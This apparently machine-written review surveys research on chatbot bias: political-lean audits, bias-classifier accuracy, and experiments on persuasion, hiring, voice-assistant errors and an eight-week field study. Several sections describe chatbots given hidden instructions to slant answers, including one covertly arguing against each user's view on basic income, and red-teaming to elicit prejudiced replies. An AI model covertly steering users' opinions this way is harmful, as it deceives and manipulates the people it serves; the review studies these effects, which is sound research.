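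A Danish test used a request closer to one a voter might really make. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes how, in February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues first had several models answer questionnaires written for Danish election candidates. The answers placed the models at the centre or to the left of it. The researchers then invented voters, using real candidates' answers, and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, and some never gave Venstre or the Conservative People's Party as a first choice.

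The recommendations don't simply follow from the questionnaires. The Red–Green Alliance is on the far left, but an auditor who knew only that the models leaned left would not have predicted recommendations for Liberal Alliance, a free-market party of the right. Voters whose views match Venstre's also get a poorer answer about which party to vote for because of their politics.

Developers prefer to test whether a chatbot treats both political sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave six models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and checked whether both got equally full and helpful replies. The test would count it as bias if a chatbot wrote a persuasive essay for one side and three cautious sentences for the other. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, the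 two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Grok's high score is consistent with the Brookings finding, because a chatbot may favour one side when it has to choose and still write equally good essays for both. Writing equally good essays probably matters more to most users, who ask for help with an argument more often than they ask a chatbot how it would vote. OpenAI also ran its own test, with 500 prompts. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports a 30% reduction in bias for GPT-5, but a relative reduction doesn't show how much bias is left.

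### How well automatic checks find bias

No company can have people read millions of replies, so developers and auditors rely on software to find the biased ones. Zhou and colleagues built the CDial-Bias dataset to train such software. At least three annotators labeled each of its 28,343 question-and-reply pairs in four steps. They decided whether the reply could be understood without the question; whether it expressed bias, merely discussed it or was irrelevant; which group it concerned; and whether its attitude was biased, neutral or opposed to bias. A pair was labeled "biased" if even one annotator voted for that label, and about a quarter of the pairs were.

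The researchers scored their classifiers with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are biased, and recall, the share of biased replies that the classifier flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zhou and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 score of 59.87 out of 100 on biased replies, against 13.9 for a commercial filter from the Chinese company Baidu. Guessing labels at random, in proportion to how common each one was, scored 26.97, so the filter did worse than chance. Baidu had built it to flag openly toxic text, and most of the biased replies contained none.

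A classifier with an F1 of 60 may catch more or less than 60% of biased replies. It catches exactly 60% if its precision is also 60%, but a classifier that catches 90% with a precision of 45% has the same F1, as does one that catches 45% with a precision of 90%. A developer would choose between these based on whether missed bias or false alarms do more harm.

Replies were harder to classify when their meaning depended on the question. Averaged over all the labels, a simpler version of the classifier scored 67.79 on replies that make sense by themselves and 55.58 on replies that need the question. For example, "Yes, most of them" can be an insult or a statement of fact, and a filter that processes only the reply can't distinguish the two.

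Rare bias is even harder to detect reliably, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the classifier has a precision and recall of 60% on data where a quarter of the replies are biased, as in CDial-Bias. This means it wrongly flags about 14% of harmless replies. If it performed equally well on a million real replies, of which 1,000 were biased, it would catch 600 of them but also flag about 137,000 harmless ones. Only one flagged reply in 230 would be biased. Most real replies are about topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, and would be easier to clear than arguments about race. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless replies, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms while catching 600 biased replies, so a company that blocked every flagged reply would annoy many more users than it protected.

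Automatic graders have improved since 2022, but unevenly. Wan and colleagues' program agreed with human judgement 93% of the time on a sample in which half the replies were biased. Its task was fairly easy, since it only had to recognise whether a chatbot had agreed, chosen or explained. Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a harder task. At first it labelled almost any difference between two replies a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the names. They solved this by hiding the names and making the model work out which reply had gone to which group.

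After that, the grader's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with people's ratings at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.67 for stereotypes about Black people and only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people. A low measured rate of bias against people with Hispanic names could therefore partly reflect the grader's failure to detect it.

Le Jeune and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked their 23 models to rate the associations in the stories. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the human panel. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, but they underrated the harm of those about age, religion, income, education and immigration. Income and education were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful associations, so a model that checks its own replies would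 be less likely to catch harmful ones on these subjects. The panel was British and about 90% White, and a different panel might have rated the associations differently.

Graders can also disagree about what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts from the company's political test, the largest discrepancy was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on which model did the grading.

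None of these studies measured how many biased replies a working chatbot's filters stop before a user sees them. The worked example assumes that checks catch 60%, which is in line with the best CDial-Bias classifier if its precision and recall were about equal, and none of the studies has a better public figure. A filter that examines one reply at a time, however good, must catch close to none of the associations in StereoTales or the slight differences in advice between men and women.

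## Experiments on what biased replies do to people

To measure how biased replies affect the people who read them, researchers randomly assign people to a biased system or a comparison system and then compare the groups. Audits can't measure these effects because they cover only the text of the replies. Most of these experiments concern political opinions, or decisions about purchases and job applicants. Far fewer measure whether a biased reply hurts the people it stereotypes or serves badly.

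### Chatbots with instructions to be partisan

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the kind of program behind current chatbots.) All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers created the slant by adding a hidden instruction to each message, such as to respond as "a radical left US Democrat" without mentioning the word "liberal". The researchers told participants only that they would be using AI language models.

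In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political questions before and after exchanging at least three messages with the chatbot to learn more. One question was about a cause that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The other was about a liberal cause, such as keeping the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trafficking in wildlife and plants.

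Democrats who discussed the conservative cause with the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards it, compared with Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved away from the same cause. The conservative chatbot had no clear effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it and could not shift much further.

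On the liberal causes, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which had itself moved both parties to the left. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans have no settled position on obscure questions. A plain description of a law against wildlife trafficking may also be enough to win support for it. A chatbot can evidently shift opinion to one side even when it is told to be neutral.

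The other task was more like asking for advice. Participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between four services. They proposed a budget, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. Budgets shifted most among people whose chatbot leaned against their own party. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
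|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

On a city budget of $100 million, the average Democrat in this group would have moved $8.4 million out of education and welfare after a short conversation. However, the table compares each person's final budget with their first, and some people would have changed their minds after talking to any chatbot. Only four of the eight shifts differed significantly, at the 5% level, from those among people who used the neutral chatbot.

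### Noticing the slant did not help

Afterwards, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of those who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased. This figure isn't comparable to the 5% in the worked example of lost users, because these chatbots were instructed to be partisan and the question suggested that there might be bias to notice. Some people might have given the same answer about a neutral chatbot.

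The participants who noticed the bias moved about as far as those who did not, and the researchers found no significant effect of noticing in either task. This casts doubt on the assumption that users correct for a bias once they see it. If the result holds up, a warning label would do little to protect users, who could recognise a slant, go along with it and keep using the chatbot.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Only about 50 people in each party noticed the bias, spread over two kinds of slant, so the researchers could have missed a considerable reduction in its effect. They also could not randomly assign people to notice. Those who noticed may have received more blatant replies, which would have influenced them more and so hidden any protection that noticing gave. Fisher and colleagues warn that the test had limited statistical power.

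Among Democrats discussing conservative causes, those who said they knew more than most about AI were harder to sway. There were weaker hints of this in the budget task. This knowledge, too, predated the experiment, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

When the researchers had GPT-4 classify the budget conversations, they found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the three chatbots, all of which often appealed to values and authority. The slanted chatbots differed in what they emphasised. The conservative one wrote about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. Every sentence in such a reply can be reasonable, which makes it hard for a reader or a filter to flag any of them.

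### A slant that nobody asked for

Few companies tell their chatbot to answer as a radical, so for ordinary use it matters more whether a chatbot's default slant also changes people's opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

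Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read one of three versions of a GPT-4o summary. For the default version, the researchers asked the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it political opinions from survey data so that it framed the events in a liberal or conservative way. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
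|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The default summary moved opinion half as far as the deliberately liberal one, even though nobody had asked for it to be slanted. The default summary's effect is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of it would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

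The evidence for an effect is also weaker for the default summary than for the liberal one. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the liberal summary moved all three groups, but the default summary had no significant effect on any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence that the default summary had no effect in these groups.

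Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard, so readers may see GPT-4o's framing as a further lean to the left or as a correction, depending on which way they think Wikipedia leans. Both events were also left-wing protests, which any writer might describe sympathetically. But Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing when it summarised anti-union protests and race riots against Black people, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

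Even a shift of 0.14 SD could matter if millions of people learn their history from the same model, because its small errors all point in the same direction, while the mistakes of many different teachers would partly cancel out. But people also learn from other sources, and an eight-week field experiment found only a small effect in ordinary use.

### Summaries of product reviews

A change of emphasis can also affect what people say they would buy. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that language models changed the sentiment of a text in 26.42% of cases, for example by turning a negative review into a neutral summary. They had people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70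 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review.

The difference is 32 percentage points, so stated purchases were about 62% higher, not 32% as Alessa and colleagues describe it. But the researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the review's tone, such as from negative to positive, and these changes are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the direction of every change in 1,000 Amazon reviews. The four models turned a negative review into a positive summary in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases.

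The models also didn't generally make reviews more positive. GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% less positive, and two Llama models were also close to balanced. The fourth model, Phi-3, made 10.7% of them more positive and 23.8% less positive. A shopper reading ordinary summaries might therefore buy no more than before, or even less. The purchase experiment shows that people follow a summary's tone when it differs sharply from the original's, but it doesn't show that chatbots inflate sales.

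This kind of bias belongs with the history summaries, even though it is neither social nor political, because in both cases readers relied on the machine's version without the original beside them. The same could happen with a summary of a job applicant's references, where a change of tone could keep the applicant from getting an interview.

### Recommendations about job applicants

A person who relies on a biased chatbot may harm somebody else. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied this in hiring, with 528 people in the United States who made 1,526 usable decisions. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. Names and membership of student or heritage groups signalled their race. The researchers gave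 these four similar qualifications, using work histories that other people had rated in advance. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

With three places and four good candidates, a participant who rejected the fifth had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got the majority. Participants made their first choice without help and then three more with recommendations from a simulated AI. In the neutral condition, it recommended one candidate from each group. In the severe condition, it recommended both members of one group and nobody from the other. In the moderate condition, it copied the preferences three real language models had shown when ranking similar résumés for the researchers. For some participants, the researchers reversed the moderate and severe biases to test whether people would also follow a bias that contradicted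 common stereotypes.

The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner. Its last column follows from the design. A non-White candidate gets an interview half the time when White candidates win the majority, and every time when they don't:

chance of interview = 0.5 × share of White majorities + share of non-White majorities

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did | Interview chance of each non-White candidate |
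|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 75% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 76% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 63% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 55% |
| Moderate, for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 88% |
| Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 95% |

Without AI, the participants showed almost no racial preference for these jobs, so the biased recommendations introduced the discrimination. Participants mirrored the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate (*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, University of Washington, 2025) and resisted slightly when it was severe. They followed the AI about as readily for low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, as for the others.

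The moderate condition is the most informative because its bias came from real models. These models turn texts into numbers and rank them by similarity. They don't hold conversations, but an employer could easily use a chatbot to present their rankings.

Participants probably followed the AI more often than they would have if the candidates had been unequal. All four serious candidates were about equally good and the participant had to leave one out, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. A recruiter who thought one candidate was clearly better would have more reason to overrule the AI. In real hiring, though, near-ties are common, and a recruiter with hundreds of applications to read may spend less than a minute on each.

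Some participants followed the AI's recommendations even though they thought little of them. For well-paid jobs, people who rated the advice as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White ones than when they had no AI. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias barely changed choices when it agreed with stereotypes about who does which job, but shifted them by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Together with Fisher and colleagues' result on noticing, the comparisons suggest that a low opinion of the advice does not reliably protect people from its influence.

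There is some evidence that training can help. Half the participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. They chose up to 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant.

In this setting, the people harmed are not the ones who decide whether to use the system. A rejected applicant never sees the recommendation and has no say in whether the employer keeps the software. The recruiter sees three reasonable choices and a task finished on time. Such bias can therefore do serious damage without giving the employer any reason to stop using the software.

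### People whom the system serves badly

The nurse with the vague pay advice doesn't know that she got a worse answer, but a user can tell that a voice assistant has failed when it responds "I didn't understand what you said". A user who has often been misheard may take this as more than a technical fault. Voice assistants make these errors more often for Black Americans. Wenzel and colleagues cite a test of speech recognition systems from five large companies, which misrecognised an average of 35% of words from Black speakers and 19% from White speakers.

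*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) tested how such errors affect people. A microaggression is a small everyday slight, often unintended, that conveys a negative attitude to someone's group. The 54 Black and 54 White participants, all frequent users of voice technology, spoke to what they believed was a new assistant, but a researcher was playing prepared answers over a video call. The assistant got 5 of 14 requests wrong for half of each group and one wrong for the other half. It might play Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, or set a pancake timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

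Black participants who encountered many errors were more self-conscious and in a less positive mood than those who encountered one error. They also had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their group. White participants were largely unaffected, although their individual self-esteem also fell somewhat. Everyone in the high-error condition heard the same errors, so the difference must come from what the errors meant to people. Wenzel and colleagues' explanation is that Black Americans more often have others misunderstand or correct their speech, and a machine's error reminds them of this.

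Participants in the experiment also rated the assistant. Black participants rated it 5.30 on average after one error and 4.46 after five, a difference of about 0.96 SD. That is nearly seven times the shift in opinion that the default history summaries produced, although ratings of a faulty product are easier to change than political views. White participants rated the assistant slightly higher after five errors (5.06) than after one (4.77), which could be chance.

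Of these experiments, this one comes closest to linking harm with adoption, because the same errors made people feel worse and like the product less. But as in the autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues, the link is limited to bias that users can see.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm from current systems. Wenzel and colleagues based the high error rate on the 35% figure, which counts misrecognised words, but an assistant can mishear a word and still carry out the request. The size of the effects is also uncertain because each condition had only 27 people. The experiment may also understate the harm, because it measured only one short session and some users may have similar problems at home every day.

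Interviews have produced similar findings. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on the emotional effects of bias in speech recognition, summarises earlier research in which African American users described frustration, resignation and a sense that the technology was not designed for them. In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) note that researchers had mostly recorded poor service to people of colour and non-native speakers as a harm in itself, without asking how it affected users' lives. One of their participants depicted the harm as red sparks bursting from her voice assistant.

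### Prejudiced replies from a chatbot

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul tried to make chatbots produce discriminatory replies about people like them. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Many South Koreans look down on graduates of these universities, and employers may rate them lower than graduates of elite universities for the same work.

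After the session, the participants reported more distress and a more negative mood than before. Their regard for their group fell, but their individual self-esteem did not change. Both measures had been lower in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the Korean participants were looking for prejudice and could blame the chatbot when they found it, whereas someone whom a voice assistant mishears may wonder whether they spoke badly.

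This is much weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment. There was no comparison group, so some of the distress might have come from a tiring session of two hours or more, or from thinking about discrimination at all. The participants also met far more prejudice than an ordinary user would, because they were provoking it. Many also felt empowered by helping to protect others.

The choice of participants could bias the result in either direction. Kim and colleagues selected people who had already suffered from the stereotype and who may therefore have been more sensitive to it. But they excluded seven applicants with symptoms such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, to avoid causing fresh trauma, and these people might have reacted most strongly.

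### Short tasks and missing injuries

All these experiments give people a task and measure the result immediately or soon afterwards. Fisher and colleagues' participants exchanged about five messages with the chatbot on average, and nobody checked whether they still held their new opinions a week later. The participants also had little at stake, because they were spending an imaginary city's money or choosing between fictional applicants. People might think harder about a real decision, or they might be busier and follow the advice more readily.

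Participants who disliked a chatbot also could not switch to a competitor or ignore it without giving up part of the study, so the tasks prevented the response that matters most for adoption. Ratings such as those in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment show dissatisfaction but not whether anyone would stop using the product, and other experiments have had to ask users separately about trust and willingness to continue.

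The total harm from these effects also depends on how often people encounter biased replies. Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots had partisan instructions for every reply, and severe bias in the hiring experiment determined every recommendation. But in OpenAI's audit of ordinary prompts, harmful stereotypes linked to the user's name were rare. Political framing may be much more common, since a model with a default slant could apply it whenever someone asks about a strike or a protest. Even if its effect on each reader is small, its total harm could then exceed that of a rarer bias that affects each reader more.

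Injury to members of stereotyped groups remains the least tested of these harms. The experiments on politics and shopping concern users' own opinions and choices, and the hiring experiment concerns invented applicants. Wenzel and colleagues measured injury to real people, but from errors rather than stereotypes. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive either demeaning chatbot replies about their own group or harmless replies, then follow them all for weeks. However, deliberately exposing people to prejudice is hard to justify, and a careful researcher would exclude those most likely to be hurt.

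## An eight-week field experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to ask a chatbot and can stop using it when they like. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slanted chatbot in conditions much closer to this everyday use. They built an assistant, let people use it for whatever they wanted, and measured the same people's opinions, how biased they found the assistant, how much they trusted it and how much they used it.

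### How the experiment worked

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. Those who enrolled were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. The assistant had the usual features, such as web search, voice and saved conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, unless the user switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

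After about four weeks, Velez and colleagues randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for the next eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. Another 632 kept it but had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. The other 1,422 got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. For the few who had no view, the assistant argued a randomly chosen side.

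The assistant had a mild instruction to bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It would then add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. For example, a supporter of basic income who asked which jobs automation threatens might get a normal answer, followed by a remark that cash for everyone would be very expensive.

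### A small change in opinion

The final survey asked three questions about basic income, including whether the government should pay every adult about $1,500 a month. The table shows how much each kind of persuasion changed people's views, and how they rated the assistant, compared with the control group.

| | Covert slant for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
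| The same, on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| "Felt biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |
| "Trying to persuade me" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate.

The tenfold gap between the two effects may overstate the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured them at different times after the persuasion. They measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have read the assistant's last argument weeks before the survey. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among participants who had given the assistant an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had given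 it one in the previous seven days. These figures are consistent with the influence fading, but Velez and colleagues warn against reading them as causal, since participants' own behaviour determined who was in each group. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

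### Why the effect was so small

The models were persuasive enough to change opinions in an earlier test with 1,000 people. A single assigned conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with a conversation on another subject.

An argument works in ordinary life only if people both receive it and accept it, a distinction Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also use in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The covert slant largely failed at both steps. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it fits many everyday questions. Money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

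The figure of 0.034 SD is the effect of being assigned to the covert group, and it includes all the people who never read a word about basic income. Simply comparing those who did with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from people who ask about recipes. The usual solution is to divide the effect of assignment by the increase in exposure that assignment caused. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points:

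effect on those exposed = effect of assignment ÷ increase in the share exposed

= 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The researchers' own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through those conversations.

The effect doubles from 0.034 to 0.068 SD when the calculation excludes people the argument never reached, so exposure explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five, from 0.068 to 0.36 SD, must have other causes, possibly fading or the weakness of the message. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, and they were an aside in an answer about something else.

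Velez and colleagues also found that the opinions of people with more exposure did not shift further. To predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade each person, they replayed that person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the effect on opinion was no larger in the first group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if influence grew in proportion to exposure, the two groups would have moved by about 0.05 and 0.02 SD, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that difference.

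A July pilot on the same assistant suggests that a covert slant can have a larger effect when the user raises the subject. For just over a week, half the 4,423 participants had an assistant that argued that social media benefits mental health and left out the harms whenever social media came up. The other half had one that gave both sides. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD while the instruction was active, five times the effect of the basic-income slant. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and by the final survey it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. Velez and colleagues had not registered the pilot's analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main experiment. But the pilot's assistant is more like an ordinary slanted chatbot, which gives one-sided answers to questions about strikes or taxes but doesn't try to raise those subjects itself.

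### The gap between survey experiments and ordinary use

The field result contrasts sharply with experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that one very large British experiment with 19 models moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across nearly 19,000 conversations. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

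These experiments pay people for their attention, but Simon considers getting attention the hard part of persuasion in real life. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, for example, only 1.7% of voters replied to a campaign's text messages from a chatbot, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. People who use a chatbot already give it their attention, but seldom for politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in late September, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues and users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%.

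AI persuasion could still be useful to a campaign. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A shift of one percentage point, the size of the covert effect, could also decide a close election.

Because of this gap, researchers can't estimate the effect of biased replies in general just by multiplying the effect of an assigned conversation, such as the shifts in the imaginary mayors' budgets, by the number of users. Most users seldom raise the subject.

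### What participants noticed

On a five-point scale, the covert group rated the assistant 0.12 points more biased than the control group did. So people noticed the slant to some extent, but few could have been sure of it.

The assistant that argued openly was about ten times as persuasive, and the rise in perceived bias was also about ten times as large. With only two cases, the match may be a coincidence, but it fits Velez and colleagues' view that a company can't easily make covert persuasion stronger without making it more obvious. Grok, for instance, drew wide attention in May 2025 when it brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations.

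Members of the covert group were also less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, by 0.113 SD on each measure, or about 0.14 points out of five. This effect was larger than the one on their opinions. If all of it came from the people who had heard the assistant argue its side, their willingness fell by about 0.22 SD (0.113 divided by 0.51, as before).

These ratings are the most direct evidence so far that a slant few people clearly notice can make a chatbot less attractive, but the evidence is fragile. Velez and colleagues added the questions to their plan less than a week before the final survey and treat the answers as exploratory. After a correction for asking several questions, all four differences were only just significant at the 5% level. The average of the eight ratings was 0.08 SD less favourable in the covert group, a difference that narrowly missed the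 5% level.

The cause is also uncertain. The control group's assistant had no instruction to mention basic income, so the covert version differed from it in two ways: it took a side, and it strayed from the question. Someone asking for help with a cover letter may dislike a remark about welfare policy whichever side it takes. A third version that mentioned basic income just as often but neutrally would have separated annoyance at bias from annoyance at digressions. The researchers also report only group averages, which don't show whether the people who perceived bias were the ones who wanted to leave.

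### Trust and use did not measurably fall

The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did. Its trust was an estimated 0.026 SD higher, and the confidence interval excludes a loss larger than about 0.035 SD. People therefore became less willing to use the assistant without trusting it measurably less. Users can evidently tire of a chatbot they still consider reliable, even though lost trust is supposed to come before lower use in the chain that starts with hidden bias. General attitudes towards AI did not worsen either, so there was no sign that dissatisfaction with this assistant spread to other assistants.

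The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more). This is only weak evidence that the slant did not drive people away, because the researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Participants held 202,521 conversations in total, or about eight per person per week. Many may have used the assistant largely to earn the money, and slight irritation would probably not have stopped them.

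The question about future use avoids this problem, because the payments were about to end. But stated intentions may not match later behavior, which nobody observed. A research tool is also easy to give up. Someone who has used a commercial chatbot for a year, and has their files and past conversations in it, might put up with more. But a paying customer also has a reason to reconsider every month.

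### From an instructed political slant to unintended social bias

The paper appeared on 30 November 2026, and other researchers have hardly had time to respond to it. Velez and colleagues list some limits that made persuasion easier than it would normally be and others that made it harder. Persuasion was easier partly because few people have firm views on basic income, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Midway through, the researchers also began giving all participants a daily lead story and suggested questions, chosen because they created openings to discuss basic income.

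Other features of the experiment probably reduced the effect. The instruction was restrained, and a determined company could also train a model to persuade. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that such training made some models up to 51% more convincing. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks, and the consent form had told them that they might encounter persuasive information, which alone may have made them wary. In the studies behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before a model tried to change their views. The consent form may also have made participants in the field experiment quicker to notice bias, in which case ordinary users would notice even less.

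Applying the result to social bias requires further assumptions. The hidden instruction made the assistant slant its replies against each participant's opinion, which is the kind of slant people are most likely to resent. A chatbot that always leaned left, as did the default history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested, would agree with many of its users, who might like it better for that. Most readers might likewise not object to a stereotype about another group, but members of that group could react far more strongly than anyone did to a sentence about cash payments.

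Worse service differs even more from what Velez and colleagues tested. Their participants could at least read the arguments about basic income, while the nurse who gets vague pay advice sees nothing to object to, so her perception of bias would probably rise by less than 0.12 SD. She could still become less willing to continue if the advice kept disappointing her, but the experiment can't show whether she would, because the hidden instruction didn't make the assistant worse at the tasks people gave it.

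## Experiments on trust and willingness to keep using a chatbot

The covertly slanted assistant in the field experiment made people slightly less willing to keep using it but did not measurably reduce their trust. Shorter experiments can help explain such results because researchers control what participants know about a chatbot and whether it agrees with them. Warning people of hostile bias lowers their trust even if the chatbot behaves as before, while harmful replies can raise trust if they please the reader.

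### Searching for faults

People looking for bias probably notice more of it than ordinary users do. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair replies. Participants could ask it anything and flag whatever they objected to. They held 551 conversations, mostly about subjects from their everyday use.

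Participants often failed to find the problems they expected, but their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose whether or not they found any.

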